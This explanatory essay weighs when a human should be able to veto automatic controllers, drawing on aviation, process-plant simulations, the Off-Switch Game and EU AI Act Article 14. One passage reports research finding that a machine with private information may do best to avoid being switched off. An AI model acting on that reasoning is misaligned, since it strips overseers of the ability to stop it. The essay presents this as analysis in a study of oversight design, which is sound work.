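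Relying on the unaided human fails in other circumstances, most obviously when the human is unconscious or disoriented. The F-16 student who blacked out in a turn survived because a controller pulled the aircraft up, which was very different from what he was doing. A filter that kept the aircraft close to how a modelled pilot would fly it could have weakened or blocked the pull-up.

It can also fail because withdrawing the assistance does not undo its effects. In the simulations, the automation's contribution ends as soon as its command is zero. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, however, the cut-out switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had put it. The simulated pilot also still has help from a separate automatic loop that stabilises the aircraft, which the filter does not check. If that loop failed, the pilot might be unable to fly the aircraft, and withdrawing the assistance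 would not help.

A safety filter can catch mistakes by either the human or the machine, without the designer having to decide which to correct, if it acts on the final command after the system has combined their inputs. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot arm, because a blend of two safe commands can itself be unsafe. In simulations, the filter kept the arm further from obstacles and reduced the time it spent too close to them, without making it worse at its task. People who operated the arm in virtual reality found the filtered assistance safer and more trustworthy, and felt less interference. However, the filter still relies on the machine's information about where the obstacles are.

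Using both kinds of filter at once would not resolve the conflict either. If a controller starts a pull-up that the pilot did not ask for, a filter on the human would keep the pilot from overriding it with the stick, and a filter on the automation would cancel the pull-up. The pull-up should continue if the pilot has blacked out and stop if the terrain data are wrong, but neither filter detects which has happened.

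## Calculating who should prevail

A designer cannot know in advance whether a particular pull-up will be necessary or mistaken, but can work out which rule loses less on average. ACAS X chooses its commands by a calculation of this kind, and the same method can decide who gets the last word. Suppose a controller has decided to intervene, and the designer is considering whether to let a human veto it. The answer depends on five numbers:

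- *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, given that the controller wants to act.
- *M* is the loss if nobody acts on a real hazard.
- *F* is the loss from acting needlessly.
- *c* is the chance that the human stops a needless action.
- *m* is the chance that the human stops a needed one.

Without a veto the controller always acts, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. With a veto it is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F* + *pmM*.

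The veto therefore helps when

(1 − *p*)*cF* > *pmM*.

The left side is the needless harm the human prevents, and the right side is the harm the human allows by stopping needed interventions.

If *p* is 0.1, *M* is 100, *F* is 5 and *c* is 0.8, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6 and the right side is 10*m*. The veto helps only if *m* is below 0.36. That is a lenient standard, since the human may wrongly block a third of the needed interventions and still do more good than harm. It gets much stricter as the controller's judgement improves:

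| Chance that the hazard is real (*p*) | The veto helps if *m* is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Any value |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 |

If the human stops needed and needless actions equally often, then *m* = *c* and the rule reduces to (1 − *p*)*F* > *pM*, which is true only when the controller should not have been acting. So if the controller's threshold is well chosen, a veto is worth having only when the human can tell needed actions from needless ones. In the example, the human has to be at least 2.2 times as likely to stop a needless action as a needed one.

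Sometimes *p* is so close to 1 that a veto would correct almost no errors. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. After a ground warning, the pilots tried to climb at maximum thrust, but they had left the speed brakes extended from the descent. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract the brakes could have prevented the crash, and finds it hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

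### The cost of waiting for an answer

The formula assumes that asking the human takes no time. If the controller has to wait, a real hazard gets worse in the meantime, even when the human raises no objection. Call this extra loss *W*. The veto now helps when

(1 − *p*)*cF* > *p*[*mM* + (1 − *m*)*W*].

Consider a car at 90 km/h that must start braking at 8 m/s² now to stop in time. If it waits *t* seconds, it hits the obstacle with a fraction 0.64*t* of its original energy. Suppose that the harm is proportional to this energy, so that *W* is 64*t*, and that the driver would wrongly stop only one needed intervention in ten. With the other numbers as before, the veto helps only if

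*t* < (36 − 10)/(0.9 × 64) ≈ 0.45 seconds.

Few drivers could understand the question and answer it that quickly, but pilots have longer. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) compares 15 to 35 seconds for a TCAS command and 20 to 30 seconds for an urgent terrain warning with just a few seconds for a collision warning in a car.

The machine can avoid the wait by acting and informing the human at the same moment. Inagaki and colleagues added this option to Sheridan's ten-level scale in 1997 as "level 6.5", between a time-limited veto and a machine that acts first and reports afterwards. If the human can still cancel the action, *W* disappears, but cancelling avoids only the part of *F* that has not yet happened. This works well for braking, where the first half-second of a mistaken intervention does little damage, but poorly for an action that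 nobody can undo.

Giving the operator a veto can be faster overall than letting automation act first. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear power station, in which automation could wait for approval before closing a valve, allow time for a veto, or close the valve and then inform the operator. Allowing a veto gave the shortest expected time to finish the task, while acting first was best for the operator's mental workload. Both the simulated human and automation could fail, which may be why the most automatic arrangement was not the fastest.

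### Engine failure near take-off decision speed

Time matters most when the right decision changes from one second to the next. For example, an airliner accelerating down a runway has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, but if it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. V1 depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

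The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop. Suppose an aircraft is travelling at 75 m/s, is accelerating at 2 m/s² and can brake at 3 m/s². If the pilot waits two seconds before braking, the aircraft stops about 257 m further down the runway.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's 2000 calculation compared people and automation only on the accuracy of their choices, according to Parasuraman and Byrne (2002). Inagaki's model of the take-off decision also accounts for the time available. In the model, the engine sensor can give a false alert, and the pilot can misread the situation because a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also be unable to decide whether the alert is true. The consequences of a wrong or late decision vary with the circumstances.

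Inagaki then calculated the expected loss, given that an alert has sounded, if the decision belongs to the pilot or to the computer. Inagaki concluded that neither should always have it:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- In between, the choice depends on the situation.

This agrees with the veto formula. At low speed *W* is small, so letting the pilot check for a false alert does little harm. Close to V1, the pilot may make the correct choice too late.

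Inagaki proves the result for the model, but the proof doesn't give the speed at which authority should pass between pilot and automation on a real aircraft. That speed depends on how often sensors give false alerts and how often pilots hesitate. Pilots would also need to know who was in charge at each moment of the take-off run.

A less drastic remedy is to change the message shown to the pilot. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to translate it under pressure. In an experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found that displaying "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional message. But Inagaki reports that the better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between the pilot and the computer did. The display also makes the computer's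 mistakes more persuasive, since a false "Abort" gives the pilot less to question than a doubtful engine reading.

Designers also influence the decision by withholding information. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilot keeps full authority but doesn't hear an alarm that might prompt a disastrous late attempt to stop.

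### Conflicts in process plants

In an oil or chemical plant, the operator and the controller may have minutes to settle a disagreement. Wen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, divides their conflicts into three kinds. In an observation conflict, they have different readings of the same quantity. In an interpretation conflict, they understand the situation differently, as when the operator dismisses an alarm that the controller treats as a real fault. In an action conflict, they give incompatible commands.

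Wen measures an observation conflict by the gap

*d* = *x*ᴄ − *x*ʜ,

where *x*ᴄ is the controller's reading and *x*ʜ is the human's. A conflict exists when the gap exceeds one standard deviation of the normal readings. If it is growing, the conflict is getting worse, and if an intervention makes it start to shrink, the conflict is on its way to resolution. Wen measures action conflicts in the same way, as the difference between the two commands.

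One standard deviation is a very sensitive limit. If the gap is normally distributed with that standard deviation, it will exceed the limit about 32% of the time even when nothing is wrong. Wen acknowledges that the limit is strict and that gaps can exceed it while the plant is operating normally, but values the early warning.

The main example is a simulated separator, a tank that splits crude oil from gas. The tank is 1 m high, and the controller tries to keep the oil at 0.5 m. In one scenario the controller's sensor shows the level rising while the operator, reading a separate gauge, sees it falling. The controller closes the inlet valve and the operator opens it. After 500 seconds the valve breaks and opens fully, and 20 seconds later the tank overflows. Wen's risk score rises long before that:

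| Time since the sensor began to drift | Gap between the readings | Risk score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 cm | 0.09 |
| 60 seconds, when the controller raises an alarm | 4 cm | 0.50 |
| 80 seconds | 5 cm | 0.77 |
| 500 seconds, when the valve breaks | 30 cm | 1.00 |

The score multiplies a probability by a severity. Wen calculates the probability from the size of the gap and the severity from that probability, so the score contains no separate information about the conflict's possible consequences. In another scenario, sand on the sensor produced a gap of about 15 cm while the oil stayed at a safe level throughout. The same formula would give that harmless conflict a score of almost exactly 1. The score can show that the two parties disagree badly, but it can't replace *p* or *M* in the veto rule.

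Wen's second example is a simulated stirred-tank reactor, in which a coolant jacket controls the temperature of a chemical reaction. Five kinds of cyberattack cause conflicts between the operator and the controller, and two of them show why the size of a conflict is a poor guide to who should prevail.

In the first of these, a hacker changes the target concentration from 2 to 2.5 kmol/m³, and the controller cools the reactor to reach the false target. When the operator tries to warm it again, the controller reverses the correction. The operator is right, and a veto would have helped.

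In the second, the hacker adds a growing error to the coolant command, at 0.1 K per second. The controller compensates by lowering its own command from 299 K to its limit of 276 K, which takes

(299 − 276)/0.1 = 230 seconds.

The concentration stays normal during that time, so an operator who watched only the product would notice nothing until the controller had used up its whole margin. Wen's simulated operator notices the falling command and tries to raise it. The controller's command is correct here, because raising it would help the hacker.

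Wen suggests treating a conflict as a possible attack, and perhaps disconnecting the network, once its risk score reaches half the maximum. That threshold seems unreliable. Wen notes that false data from a hacked sensor have the same consequences as an ordinary sensor fault, so a score based on those consequences can't tell an attack from a fault.

The thesis leaves fairly open how to resolve a conflict, though it points to five strategies people use with each other: avoiding, competing, compromising, accommodating and collaborating. Wen and Khan (2024), in *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, adapt strategies of this sort to a person and an AI system and look for the one that minimises the calculated risk. They apply the model to the separator again. Compromise would be a bad choice in the overflow scenario, because averaging "open"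 and "close" could leave the valve where it was while the real level kept falling.

These methods have been tested only on simulated plants. In the thesis's separator simulation, a simple proportional controller stood in for the operator, while the reactor's operator was assumed to agree with the automation until an attack began. The valve's failure also appears to have been written into the simulation, because the equations describe the flow of oil but not the strain on the valve. These tests don't show how often a real operator would block an unnecessary action or a necessary one.

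### A machine that is unsure what people want

The controller may be uncertain about what the human wants as well as about the hazard. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch the machine off. It is designed to get the best result for the human but is uncertain how much the human values the action.

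Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the machine assigns a 60% probability to the good outcome. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Letting the human decide is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once.

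More generally, if *U* is the action's value to the human and *E* means the average over the machine's beliefs, the gain is

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0).

This is never negative. It is zero if the machine is certain whether the action is good or bad, because the human's choice then gives it no new information.

The gain shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

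0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

The gain over acting at once is then 4 − 10*e*, which falls to zero when the human is wrong 40% of the time. The veto rule gives the same limit when *p* = 0.6, *M* = *F* = 10, *c* = 1 − *e* and *m* = *e*. A machine that is certain its action is good loses by waiting if there is any chance the human will stop it.

The result supports building machines that remain uncertain about human aims, but it assumes that the human has at least as much information about the action as the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that a machine with private information may do best to avoid being switched off, even when the human is perfectly rational. A ground-avoidance system that has detected a hill hidden by cloud is in roughly that position, because it has the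 same goal as the pilot but the pilot can't see the hill that would justify letting it continue.

### Uncertain inputs

The arithmetic is the easy part. For rare hazards, *p* may be almost unknown. Suppose a controller has intervened five times, always needlessly. The 95% upper limit on *p* is then

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

If *p* is close to zero, any human veto will help. If it is 0.45, with the losses and *c* from the first example, the human must wrongly stop fewer than 5% of the needed actions for the veto to help. Five more years without a real emergency may not show which value is closer to the truth. An average can also mislead, because *p* may be high in one setting and low in another.

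The human's error rates are no more stable. In the Toulouse robot experiment, nine of 13 operators persisted in overriding a necessary return to base, so *m* was about 0.69 during an episode of perseveration. Inagaki cites experiments in which tired people were less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. In other experiments he cites, automation that people started themselves helped less when the workload rose suddenly. Error rates measured on rested operators in a quiet room therefore probably overstate the value of a veto.

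The human and the machine may also be wrong for the same reason. If a faulty sensor feeds both the controller and the operator's display, the operator is less likely to stop any needless action the fault causes. If 60% of needless actions come from such faults, and the operator stops 20% of these and 80% of the others, *c* falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the highest acceptable *m* in the first example falls from 0.36 to about 0.2.

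Plant designers often multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, gives typical figures of 0.01 for the failure of a control loop and 0.1 for an operator's failure to respond to an alarm. If the failures are independent, both happen with a probability of 0.001. If one control failure in ten also guarantees that the operator will fail, the figure becomes

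0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0019,

nearly twice as high. Wen says that researchers have paid too little attention to human and AI failures in combination.

People can also come to depend on the machine to alert them when it is failing. In an experiment that Inagaki describes, 20 students supervised a cruise controller that could not brake hard enough for some emergencies. In seven trials it correctly alerted them when they needed to take over. In the next trial the car ahead braked hard but the controller gave no alert, and the students were significantly slower to respond. Their earlier performance would have been a poor guide to how well they could take over without an alert.

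A car's errors in judging the traffic may be linked to its errors in judging the driver, although Inagaki and Sheridan assume the two are independent. For a lane change, the car may infer the driver's intention from glances at the side mirror. But a driver may glance there repeatedly because a fast car is coming up behind, with no intention of pulling out. The car is then most likely to misread the driver when the next lane is unsafe. This does little harm if the car responds by stiffening the steering, since a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel it, but a warning sound would be a nuisance.

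### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ask designers to calculate whether a veto reduces expected loss. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
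- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article sets no limit on how often the human may be wrong. The words "appropriate and proportionate" may allow a system to briefly refuse an override when stopping would be more dangerous, but regulators have not yet applied the article to such a case. The requirement for a safe state also matters because a robot can usually stop where it is, while an exothermic reactor may need continued cooling.

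These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, lorries, civil aircraft, railways, marine equipment or farm vehicles, which have their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain new rules under those laws. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover Auto GCAS on an F-16.

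The Act's high-risk category covers process plants only in part. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. An AI safety component in a chemical plant could still qualify through the rules for a product such as pressure equipment. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so an ordinary controller like the one in Wen's separator would probably not count as AI, even if its actions conflicted seriously with the operator's.
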